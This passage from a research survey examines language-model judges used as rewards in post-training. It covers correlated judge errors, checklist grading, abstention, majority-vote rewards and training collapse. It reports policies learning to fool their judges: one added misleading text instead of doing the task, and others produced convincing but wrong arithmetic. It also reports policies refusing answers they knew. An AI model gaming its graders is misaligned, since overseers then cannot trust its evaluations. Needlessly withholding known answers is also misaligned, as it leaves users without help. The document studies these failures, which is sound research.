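In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 models to predict its 0-to-9 scores for whole responses. Some of these trained judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned in writing first.

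| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' final scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, own reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

Agreement scores poorly predicted the result of training. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it, and using a larger judge only delayed this. Rubrics written by the gold judge raised agreement but didn't prevent the exploitation.

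Liu and colleagues inspected roughly 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy, one of those that had seemed successful after training on the gold judge's style of reasoning. The policy consistently failed to do what the user had asked and added text that misled the judge about the quality of the answer. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this didn't help. The same tactic also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 percent of the time in a public benchmark.

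Judges that learned to reason without the gold judge's examples produced policies that fooled only the training judge. Judges that learned from those examples probably picked up some of the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy trained to exploit the copy could also exploit the original.

An evaluator that shares the training judge's errors can't reveal that a policy has inherited them. Suppose a policy has learned 1,000 false claims that its training judge accepts. An evaluator that accepts 10 percent of false claims, independently of the training judge, will catch about 900. One that shares 600 of the training judge's errors will catch at most 400, and one that shares them all will catch none. The probe experiments came close to the last case, because Gemini both labelled the training data and scored the results.

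### How independent are different judges?

Judge models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for correlated labels given earlier, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

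All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Errors were nearly as correlated between models from different families as between models from the same family, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike.

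Some of these items are ambiguous, and a model that sides with a large minority of people isn't clearly wrong. But on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, they were equivalent to 1.99. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels.

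None of these figures comes from grading rubrics. The closest evidence is *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares language models with cheaper, specialised judges. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors that one of the specialised judges made. A stronger evaluator may not help either, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. A policy in training is usually less accurate than its judge, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate less accurate models because they mark a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

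Mahmoud and colleagues' three-member panel would be worth about 1.7 independent votes if its members' errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel members and both training judges with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per subject on answers by older models. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1 in the two subjects, so the comparison with experts is no reason to trust the panel over it. The strong judge may well have been right in some of the cases it passed and the panel rejected. The weak judge scored lower than all of them, at 76.3 and 74.5, which supports the main comparison between the two training judges.

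### A less accurate judge with better policies

Grading by criteria can still train a better policy than an overall score. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored two responses to each instruction on every item, with help from small programs for items such as word counts. The researchers treated the response with the higher weighted average as the better one, then used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with the clearest differences. For comparison, they also had pairs chosen by two reward models, which are judges trained on preferences to give each response one score.

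| Source of the preference pairs | Judge's accuracy on RewardBench, reasoning | Policy on IFEval | Policy on FollowBench | Policy on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 77.3 | 71.4 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 98.1% | 76.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 97.3% | 76.0 | 70.4 | 38.1 |
| Same 72B judge, no checklist | not reported | 75.2 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with checklist | 88.5% | 78.6 | 75.3 | 37.1 |

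The checklist judge was less accurate than both reward models in most categories of RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two responses. Yet the policy trained with it did best on IFEval and FollowBench, which measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. Razin and colleagues' work on score variance also showed that accuracy isn't the only thing that determines how well a judge works for training.

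The result depends on the test, however. The Skywork policy won clearly on AlpacaEval, which compares general answers. FollowBench counts how often a response meets all the stated constraints, so it measures much the same thing as a checklist. IFEval checks constraints with programs, so it can't share a model judge's errors. But the checklist policy gained only 1.3 points on IFEval, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that small differences on that test are probably noise.

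The fairest comparison is with the same 72-billion-parameter judge used without a checklist. The policy trained on that judge's labels scored 70.3 on FollowBench, while the policy trained on checklist labels scored 73.8 even when the programs were left out. Breaking the question into criteria evidently improved the same model's labels.

These policies also had less opportunity to exploit the judge than those of Mahmoud and colleagues, because the judge scored all the responses before training began. Even so, in early runs the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues then gave every checklist an extra criterion requiring a direct response without excessive or off-topic material.

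## Judges that doubt a whole kind of question

Developers often want a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. If that reply earns some reward, a policy can avoid a judge's false rejections by not answering. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what policies learn from a judge when this option is available. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions from memory or admit ignorance. Each run used GRPO on 750 questions from one of three public collections (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open) and tested the policy on about 750 others. Each label covers a whole answer, but the answers are a few words long, so they resemble single claims.

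### Why a strict judge looks attractive

An accepted answer gets a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. If the judge's verdicts are correct, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" whenever the policy is more likely to be right than wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists this 50 percent threshold among several natural choices for grading. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used rewards of +1, −1 and 0 for the same three outcomes, which is the same scheme on a different scale.

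A judge's errors move the threshold. By the formula for random errors, a policy that is right with probability $p$ earns $a + Jp$ on average by answering, where $a$ is the false acceptance rate. Answering therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{0.5 - a}{J}$$

Yue and Vance's main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing a reference. They made it stricter by raising the minimum probability for an answer to pass. The table shows the judge's error rates on Llama's answers to the PopQA training questions, the threshold those rates imply, and how the trained policy behaved on new questions.

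| Answers the judge accepts | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Answering pays above | Policy's wrong answers | Policy's "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (default) | 49% | 13% | 3% | 18% | 1% |
| 64% (as many as the answer key) | 18% | 26% | 57% | 6% | 26% |
| 49% | 6% | 42% | 85% | 2% | 48% |
| 37% | 2% | 56% | never | 0.4% | 61% |

At the default setting, the judge accepts about half of all wrong answers, so even a guess earns as much as "I don't know" and the policy hardly ever abstains. A stricter judge removes most of the wrong answers but also rejects many correct ones. Llama answered 83 percent of these questions correctly, so any judge that accepts only 35 percent of its answers must reject at least about 58 percent of the correct ones.

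At the strictest setting, the policy answered 39 percent of the new questions, presumably because it had learned which questions the judge tends to accept answers to. If the judge's errors were random, the policy should have answered none, because even a certainly correct answer would pass only 44 percent of the time. When Yue and Vance instead used an answer key that rejected correct answers at random, 17 of 91 runs ended with the policy refusing nearly everything.

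### Verdicts on single answers

Rewarded mistakes hardly spread beyond the questions on which the judge had made them. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

An artificial judge gave a similar result. It accepted a fixed 35 percent of wrong answers, selected by a scrambling function so that there was no pattern to learn. After the policy was trained, the judge accepted 83 to 85 percent of its wrong answers to training questions, but only 35 to 36 percent on new questions, about the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised wrong answers that it already gave occasionally before training. When the untrained policy gave a wrong answer in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts, that answer became its final one in 21 to 26 percent of cases if the judge rewarded it, and in 0.5 percent if the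 judge didn't.

Yue and Vance tested whether correct verdicts teach a policy which of its answers to trust. They compared the trained policy with a simple rule that needs no training. For this rule, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and had it abstain on the questions where the fewest samples agreed, as often as the trained policy abstained. In the table, a reward of 100 means every answer was right, and the other figures are points on the same scale.

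| Grader used in training | Gained from wrong answers turned right | Lost from right answers turned wrong | Reward compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen judge shown the correct answer | 1.9 | 1.1 | +1.0 |
| The policy's own majority vote | 0.8 | 1.1 | −1.4 |

The last grader has no outside information, so its row shows how much answers change through training alone. Compared with that baseline, training with the three knowledgeable graders gained 0.4 to 1.2 points from changed answers, or about one corrected answer per hundred questions. Training mainly taught the policy to reach in one attempt the answers it could already reach by voting over 32 samples. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and the grader is unavailable when the policy answers a new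 question.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion about abstention. They compared policies trained by the *TruthRL* method with untrained ones that abstained when their sampled answers disagreed in meaning. Both abstained equally often, which matters because refusing more questions reduces mistakes even if the questions are picked at random. About 84 percent of the trained policies' refusals were on questions that the untrained policy got wrong, compared with 85 percent of the untrained policies' refusals.

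Answers improved more in Zhang and colleagues' study, by a net 5 per hundred answered questions. This may be because their policies could reason before answering, while Yue and Vance's policies replied in a few words and were penalized for drifting from the original model. Without that penalty, 22 to 94 percent of the answers to new questions changed, sometimes for the worse. The gain of one corrected answer per hundred may therefore be specific to Yue and Vance's training setup.

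Bias about the form of an answer did carry over. In all eight runs, training with a grader that rewarded long answers made the policy's answers to new questions longer. This fits the experiments with planted biases, because a policy can use the same form for any question.

### The capitals of former states

A policy can also recognise what kind of question it is given. Yue and Vance noticed that judges often rejected correct answers about states that no longer exist. They wrote new questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama answered 187 of the former-state questions and all 65 present-day questions correctly.

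Llama's 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, and it answered 12 of those correctly. At its strictest setting, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but an answer needed more than 0.98 to pass. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98 percent of the former-state capitals it had got right, including those of the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam. It did so for only 1 percent of the present-day capitals.

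The judge's strictness alone accounts for part of this loss. Policies that were trained with random rejections and abstained about as often refused 54 percent of the same capitals. The effect of which answers the judge rejects is clearer at the milder setting, where it accepts as many answers as the answer key does. At that setting, Llama refused an average of 42 percent of the former-state capitals after training with the judge, compared with 5 percent after training with random rejections. The five runs with the judge ranged from 10 to 68 percent.

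To isolate the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's rejections at that milder setting into a fixed set of labels and changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers. Llama refused 5 percent of the unseen questions about former-state capitals when all 12 were labeled as accepted, and 90 percent when all 12 were labeled as rejected. Those verdicts concern 1.6 percent of the training questions. Each version of the labels was tested in three runs, and the two ranges of results didn't overlap.

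They repeated the test with the stricter rejections of another judge, Mistral-Nemo-12B, and varied how many of the 12 answers the labels rejected. Each figure is the mean of two runs.

| Former-state answers rejected in training | Unseen capitals refused by Llama | Unseen capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

A policy's refusals also depend on the verdicts on similar questions. Some label sets rejected whole kinds of question but none about capitals. Policies trained on them abstained on about two thirds of new questions, but refused at most 2 percent of those about former states' capitals. When the same number of rejections fell on arbitrary questions, Llama refused 95 percent of the questions about former states' capitals and 60 percent of those about present-day capitals. Policies distinguished sharply between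 the two kinds of capital only when the labels rejected one and accepted the other.

In the earlier arithmetic experiments, policies avoided false rejections by answering in another language. Here, the judge would have rejected "Rome" however it was worded, so the policy could increase its reward only by abstaining.

The policies could still produce most of the answers. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama policies trained with four different strict judges gave the right capital for 95 percent of the former states they had refused to answer about, and the Qwen policies did so for 90 percent.

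### Going further than the judge

The judges rejected correct answers about former states more often than those about present-day ones, and the policies came close to a rule of refusing questions about former states and answering the others. At its strictest setting, a judge based on OLMo-2-13B rejected 84 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day ones. The policy trained with it refused 89 percent of the time on former states and 5 percent on present-day ones. Llama also refused to give most of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, between 62 and 95 percent depending on the judge.

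The reward partly explains this. If a policy can recognise the kind of question but can't predict the verdict on each answer, it earns the most reward by refusing all questions of a kind when the judge accepts less than half of the answers to them, and answering them all when the judge accepts more than half.

That can't be the whole explanation. With 4 of the 12 training answers rejected, the average reward still favored answering, yet Llama refused 85 percent of the unseen capitals. Yue and Vance also found that expected reward alone didn't explain the differences between judges. The Qwen policies were less extreme, and in seven of eight comparisons they refused a smaller share of former-state capitals than their judge would have rejected.

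A second kind of question showed a similar loss. The judges had often rejected correct answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?", so Yue and Vance tested the trained policies on 2,569 new PopQA questions. At the strictest setting, Llama policies refused 83 percent of the country questions that they had been sure of and answered correctly. The figure was 42 percent after equally strict random rejections and 3 percent after training with the answer key. At the milder setting, the judges caused no more of these refusals than random rejections did.

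### When the false rejections are everywhere

A plain answer key can also reject too many correct answers. The key for NQ-open compares an answer with a few short reference strings and rejects 37 to 39 percent of the answers that a more careful check accepts. With that false rejection rate and almost no false acceptances, answering raises the policy's expected reward only if its confidence is at least 80 percent.

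These rejections fall on all kinds of question, and the policies learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70 percent of new questions, and the policies from four of the six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to everything. Those four policies also became less accurate. When they couldn't refuse, they were right on 4 percent of questions, compared with 26 percent before training.

Wei and colleagues saw much the same when they replaced their model judge with a rule-based checker. The policy answered only 3.6 percent of questions wrongly, but judging by its overall score, it answered almost none correctly. Recovering from this state is difficult because GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical replies. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically and finds that the usual drift penalty protects against it less than simpler models suggest.

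### What the usual figures hide

A policy can stop answering a whole kind of question with little effect on its overall scores. Among the 750 ordinary test questions from PopQA, only 11 asked for a former-state capital that Llama had known, so refusing all 11 changes the abstention rate by 1.5 percentage points. In the experiment with the 12 verdicts at the milder setting, the policies that refused nearly all former-state capitals abstained on 6 percent of questions overall, while those that kept answering them abstained on 8 percent. The reward measured with the answer key fell from 74.1 to 71.4, but a reader couldn't tell from that drop which kind of question the policies had stopped answering.

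Policies can also offset the known answers they lose on the doubted kind of question by refusing fewer elsewhere. At the strictest setting, policies trained with judges refused 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections. The judges changed which known answers the policies withheld without increasing the total.

Combining several judges didn't prevent the loss. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority verdict of five judges from different developers, set to accept 35 percent of answers. This jury separated right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members, with an AUC of 0.96 on Qwen's answers and 0.90 on Llama's. But it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers, and the trained policies refused to give 85 percent (Qwen) and 95 percent (Llama) of the unseen former-state capitals.

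Voting does not remove the errors that judges share, and judges share many. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 percent of cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found many shared errors when judges used rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes another jury that failed as a reward. Using several models as judges made training on grade-school mathematics smoother, but the policy's true accuracy still declined late in training while its reward kept rising.

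Because the jury is more accurate, developers could use a less strict setting and still reject most wrong answers. One such setting would have rejected only 2 to 4 of the 12 former-state answers, but Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with it.

### The policy's own vote as the grader

If a grader's information about individual answers barely carries over to new questions, a grader without that information might work as well. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, the majority answer became the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The method needs no outside judge and needs labelled answers only to check where to set the cutoff.

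The table compares the resulting policies with ones trained on the real answer key. The last column gives the number of agreeing samples at which the untrained policy's majority answers are right half the time.

| Policy and questions | Reward with own vote | Reward with answer key | Right half the time at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 71.2 | 71.4 | 13 of 32 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 65.9 | 69.3 | 29 of 32 |
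| Qwen, NQ-open | 57.7 | 55.1 | 23 of 32 |
| Llama, PopQA | 82.9 | 83.7 | 8 of 32 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 80.5 | 81.0 | 16 of 32 |
| Llama, NQ-open | 60.9 | 59.8 | 14 of 32 |

On average, the vote came within 0.2 points of the answer key, and none of its 18 runs collapsed into general refusal. The answer key's score for Qwen on NQ-open excludes four answer-key runs that did collapse. The Qwen policies refused 9 percent of the former-state capitals they had known, and the Llama policies refused 11 percent.

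The method fails when a policy is confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, answers that Qwen gave in 20 to 25 of its 32 samples were right only 47 percent of the time, so the vote often rewarded wrong answers. The trained policy then answered nearly everything. Raising the cutoff to 27 brought the policy's reward back to the answer key's level. Majority-vote rewards in mathematics have the same weakness because, as Gupta and Joshi note, they can't correct a systematically wrong consensus.

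Setting the cutoff well takes a fair number of labelled answers. With 100 of them, the estimated cutoff for Qwen on TriviaQA ranged from 15 to 31. Choosing a high cutoff isn't safe either. When all 32 samples had to agree, Qwen refused 24 percent of the former-state capitals and Llama refused 59 percent, because the policies are less sure of these answers.

A much better grader still helps somewhat. Policies trained on Claude Sonnet 5.5's labels scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained on the vote, and policies trained on labels from the Qwen judge with access to the correct answer scored 3.1 points higher. Both groups kept their answers about the capitals of former states. However, when Yue and Vance set that Qwen judge to accept only 35 percent of answers, the Llama policies trained on its labels lost many of those answers too.

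Another option is to leave the judge at its default setting and raise the reward for "I don't know". With that reward at 0.85, policies trained with judges showed no particular loss on questions about the capitals of former states. But the lenient judge still rewarded many wrong answers, and the Qwen policy gave wrong answers 33 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for one trained with the answer key.

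Developers can also keep abstention out of training. Zhang and colleagues trained policies only to answer correctly, then used a separate probe to withhold uncertain answers. At equal answer rates, the error rate among the answers given was 1.5 points lower on average than with the *TruthRL* method. The developer can later relax the threshold without retraining. Nobody has checked whether such a probe would withhold whole kinds of answer, but if it did, the answers would remain available.

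### Counting rejections by kind

Yue and Vance recommend an audit before and after training. Before training, developers should have the judge score either answers that the untrained policy gives in nearly every sample or answers that people have checked, and count the rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, the policy will probably learn to stop answering it. After training, developers should count the policy's refusals for each kind.

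The first count doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Among answers that Llama or Qwen gave in at least 31 of 32 samples, the judges rejected 75 percent of those about former states, compared with 39 to 46 percent overall. In the test on new PopQA questions, the count predicted fairly well which kinds of question Llama would refuse at the strictest setting, with a rank correlation of 0.65. At the milder setting, where Llama refused few questions, the correlation was only 0.14.

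A greater weakness is that someone has to decide how to divide the questions into kinds. Among the ten kinds in that test, questions about capitals had the lowest share of rejections, at 18 percent, because most of the training questions concerned familiar countries. But on new questions about little-known places and former states, capitals showed the largest loss beyond what random rejections caused. An audit that treated all questions about capitals as one kind would have missed this problem.

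*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to look for such patterns without listing them in advance. The method groups preference data by topic and measures which response features the labels favour or penalise in each group. It keeps only effects that have the same direction in both halves of the data. A similar search through a judge's rejections might have separated former states from present-day ones, depending on how finely it grouped the questions.

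### What this suggests for labels on segments

Yue and Vance's evidence comes from short answers and small models. Three even smaller policies showed the same pattern more weakly. The researchers built the capitals test by hand after seeing the judges' rejections. Most conditions had only two to six runs.

The researchers also looked for a similar effect in a task where models decide whether to refuse harmful requests. Two untrained models answered 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests. The judges' rejections of harmless answers weren't concentrated in particular categories, so the researchers didn't train any policies on the task. It is unknown whether policies would inherit such doubts there.

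In a long answer, a policy could leave out a claim instead of saying "I don't know". *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found that a reward based on checking individual claims led a policy to write more general, trivially true statements. This shows that the policy moved towards safer claims, but not that it avoided a particular subject.

Under the rewards that Wen and colleagues used for Llama, true statements have a negative average reward once the judge rejects more than 8 percent of them, so a policy could learn to stop writing about a subject the judge often doubts. Suppose the judge rejects 2 percent of true statements about well-known people and 30 percent of those about obscure people. A true statement then earns about +0.15 on average if it is about a well-known person and −0.52 if it is about an obscure one. Without a strong enough reward for informative content, the policy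 would do best to keep writing about well-known people and leave out what it knows about obscure ones. Its share of correct claims could rise at the same time.

Mask-DPO might weaken the effect, because its mask makes some false rejections harmless. Nobody has tested whether a judge's doubts about a kind of claim carry over to a policy through segment labels. A direct test would follow Yue and Vance's method, changing only the labels on one kind of true claim and then counting how often the trained policy makes such claims about new subjects.

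## Judges that grade problems they cannot solve

On Yue and Vance's factual questions, a policy could either recall an answer or not, and a judge's knowledge barely carried over to new questions. In mathematics, however, a policy can work out an answer it couldn't recall, and the judge may be able to confirm that answer without being able to find it.

Finding the prime factors of 481 takes a search, but checking that 13 × 37 = 481 takes one multiplication. A judge that could not find the factors can still reward a policy that finds them. The calculations for random errors cover this case, since J doesn't depend on how often the judge can solve the problem itself.

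A policy can outperform its judge only if it sometimes writes a better answer than the judge would and the judge can recognise the policy's errors. Recognising an error can be as hard as solving the problem. For example, refuting the claim that 481 is prime takes the same search as finding its factors. Labels on steps might help, since a judge can check a multiplication inside a solution that it could not have planned. So far, researchers have mostly tested the idea with labels on whole answers.

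### An integration exam with GPT-4o as the judge

Finding an integral can take ingenuity, but anyone who can differentiate can check a proposed answer. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested models on the 20-problem qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a contest for university students. GPT-4o solved 42 percent of the exam. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model distilled from a DeepSeek reasoning model, solved 50 percent.

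GPT-4o then judged the policy's final answers during GRPO training, without reference answers. The policy's score rose to 67 percent, so its lead over the judge grew from 8 points to 25. The policy was still improving when the researchers stopped training because of the cost.

During training, the policies had to write their answers in the format of SymPy, a symbolic mathematics program that could check them. The researchers graded the final results by hand, without GPT-4o, so that a correct integral with a formatting mistake would still count. The gain therefore can't come from exploiting GPT-4o's grading errors or from learning SymPy's format.

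But on 20 problems, a rise of 17 points is only three or four more solutions. The policy had also practised on 9,000 generated variants designed to resemble the exam's problems. Simonds and colleagues report no run on this exam with true or random verdicts, and random rewards alone can raise some Qwen models' mathematics scores. The policy ended up well ahead of its judge, but the experiment doesn't show how much the judge's verdicts contributed.

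A better comparison comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. Solutions are easy to check, but this protects training only if the judge carries out the check. An untrained copy of the policy acted as the judge, with four different prompts. The policy learned to exploit the judge under three of them. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20 percent, much as it did when a program checked the answers.

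### Labellers no larger than the policy

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts, using preferences from another language model. People preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting policy's 71 percent of the time when the labeller was much larger than the policy, and 68 percent of the time when the two were the same size.

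For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. People preferred the trained policy's replies to that model's own replies 66 percent of the time. Trained policies in this study tended to write longer replies, which may have influenced the raters, but the main results held after a correction for length.

### Rewards that are more accurate than their labels

A policy's own majority vote can replace the judge in mathematics too. Suppose a policy answers the earlier problem about 10101 ten times. The right answer is 40, but the most common answer is 484, so 484 becomes the label.

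| Answer | Times given | Reward from the vote | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 484 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seven other wrong numbers | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

The label is wrong, but seven of the ten rewards are right, because most of the wrong answers don't match the label and so correctly earn no reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *TTRL* when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME problems without the answers, using the majority answer as the label. At the start, 37 percent of the labels were right, but 92 percent of the rewards were. The policy's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up 16.6 percent of the total.

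The 92 percent overstates how well the vote guides training. In the example, the vote accepts two of the nine wrong answers, both 484, and rejects the only right one, so J is −0.22. GRPO gives each 484 an advantage of +2 and gives every other answer, including the right one, −0.5. Because the errors are scattered, few wrong answers are rewarded, but the only answer that training reinforces on this question is wrong. Any useful learning has to come from questions where the majority is right, or from habits that carry over between questions.

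Accuracy on the AIME problems still rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. With a smaller Qwen model on another contest, single answers from the trained policy were over 20 points more accurate than the untrained policy's majority vote. The policy had surpassed its initial grader, but Zuo and colleagues, unlike Yue and Vance, took a new vote at every update, so the labels improved along with the policy.

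Gupta and Joshi warn that contamination affects Qwen2.5-Math's results on both the 2024 AIME and MATH-500. Contamination can't easily explain the whole improvement, because Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 also rose, from 48.6 to 63.7 percent.

### Collapse in longer runs

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, using its own majority vote on each as the answer key. At first the policy did as well as one trained on true answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Better settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable run failed after about 1,000 updates. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 updates.

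The mathematics of the vote explains why. If a share $p$ of responses give the majority answer, a full round of training with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ would raise that share to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, a share of 30 percent grows to 54, then 76, then 90 percent with each update. Real updates make smaller changes in the same direction, and the formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. As the policy concentrates on its most common wrong answers, it also loses the variety that kept most of its rewards correct.

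Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 updates, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, which helps explain Zuo et al.'s success. He et al. also trained a policy on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and it still improved on other tests. Some of the gain from majority voting evidently doesn't depend on correct labels.

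An outside check can stop a popular wrong answer from reinforcing itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to test answers before they become labels. Gupta and Joshi describe another method that requires the majority answer to pass a formal proof checker. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained on true answers.

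He and colleagues also had policies check their own Countdown answers. The rewards became less accurate around update 200, as the policy tried to exploit the check, but their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. As in Simonds and colleagues' experiments, the base model needed the right checking prompt. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both prompts tested.

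### Better policies make mistakes that are harder to catch

A fixed judge can become less accurate when the answers it grades change. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models grade one another's solutions without reference answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its J would be 0.68 on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's.

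Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake. A judge labelling the steps of such a solution would have to catch the one bad step, because the later ones would follow correctly from it.

The same experiments suggest that checking is less separate from solving than the argument assumes. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the one they were grading. On hard problems, their own answers were often wrong, and such mistakes appeared in 39 percent of the false rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges rejected 49 percent of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. More capable judges were generally better, but their balanced accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled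 off at about 0.65 (a J of about 0.30).

These figures compare different models, not one policy at different stages of training. Training also rewards a policy for making mistakes that its judge misses.

### More convincing answers that are no more correct

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a policy that judged its own answers to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Qwen3-4B answered each problem four times, and DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The required answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while true accuracy stayed at about 20 percent.

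Training hardly changed the number of wrong answers, but it made them more convincing. The untrained judge accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers before training and 91 percent afterwards. The wrong answers after training were short, neat solutions with bad arithmetic, and they also fooled judges that were not used in training. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges still accepted 55 percent of them, even though all three had to agree.

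The low accuracy left plenty of room for this, because the judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When the policy could reason and was 84 percent accurate before training, the gap was only 9 points. Training on true answers also added just 3 points of accuracy, so the policy had little room to improve by getting more answers right. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, wrong answers became more convincing in three of five runs.

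A word problem also has no shortcut for checking an answer, such as differentiating to check an integral, so checking mostly means solving the problem again. To address this, Zhou had the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. This cut the false acceptance rate to 1 percent, compared with 72 percent when the prompt only told the judge to recompute the answer. When the same method supplied the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers.

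The remedy works because Qwen3-4B can solve 93 percent of these problems when allowed to reason. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can't take advantage of checking being easier than solving. Under that rule, GPT-4o would have rejected correct answers to more than half of the problems on the integration exam. In a programming test, the rule made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse because most of its solutions were wrong.

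### Judge skill and the gap between judge and policy

A policy might exploit its judge because the judge is weak, or because the policy is close to the judge in ability. If the gap in ability matters most, any fixed judge will become easier to exploit as its policy improves. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations with 12 pairings of policy and judge on GSM8K. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as their policy.

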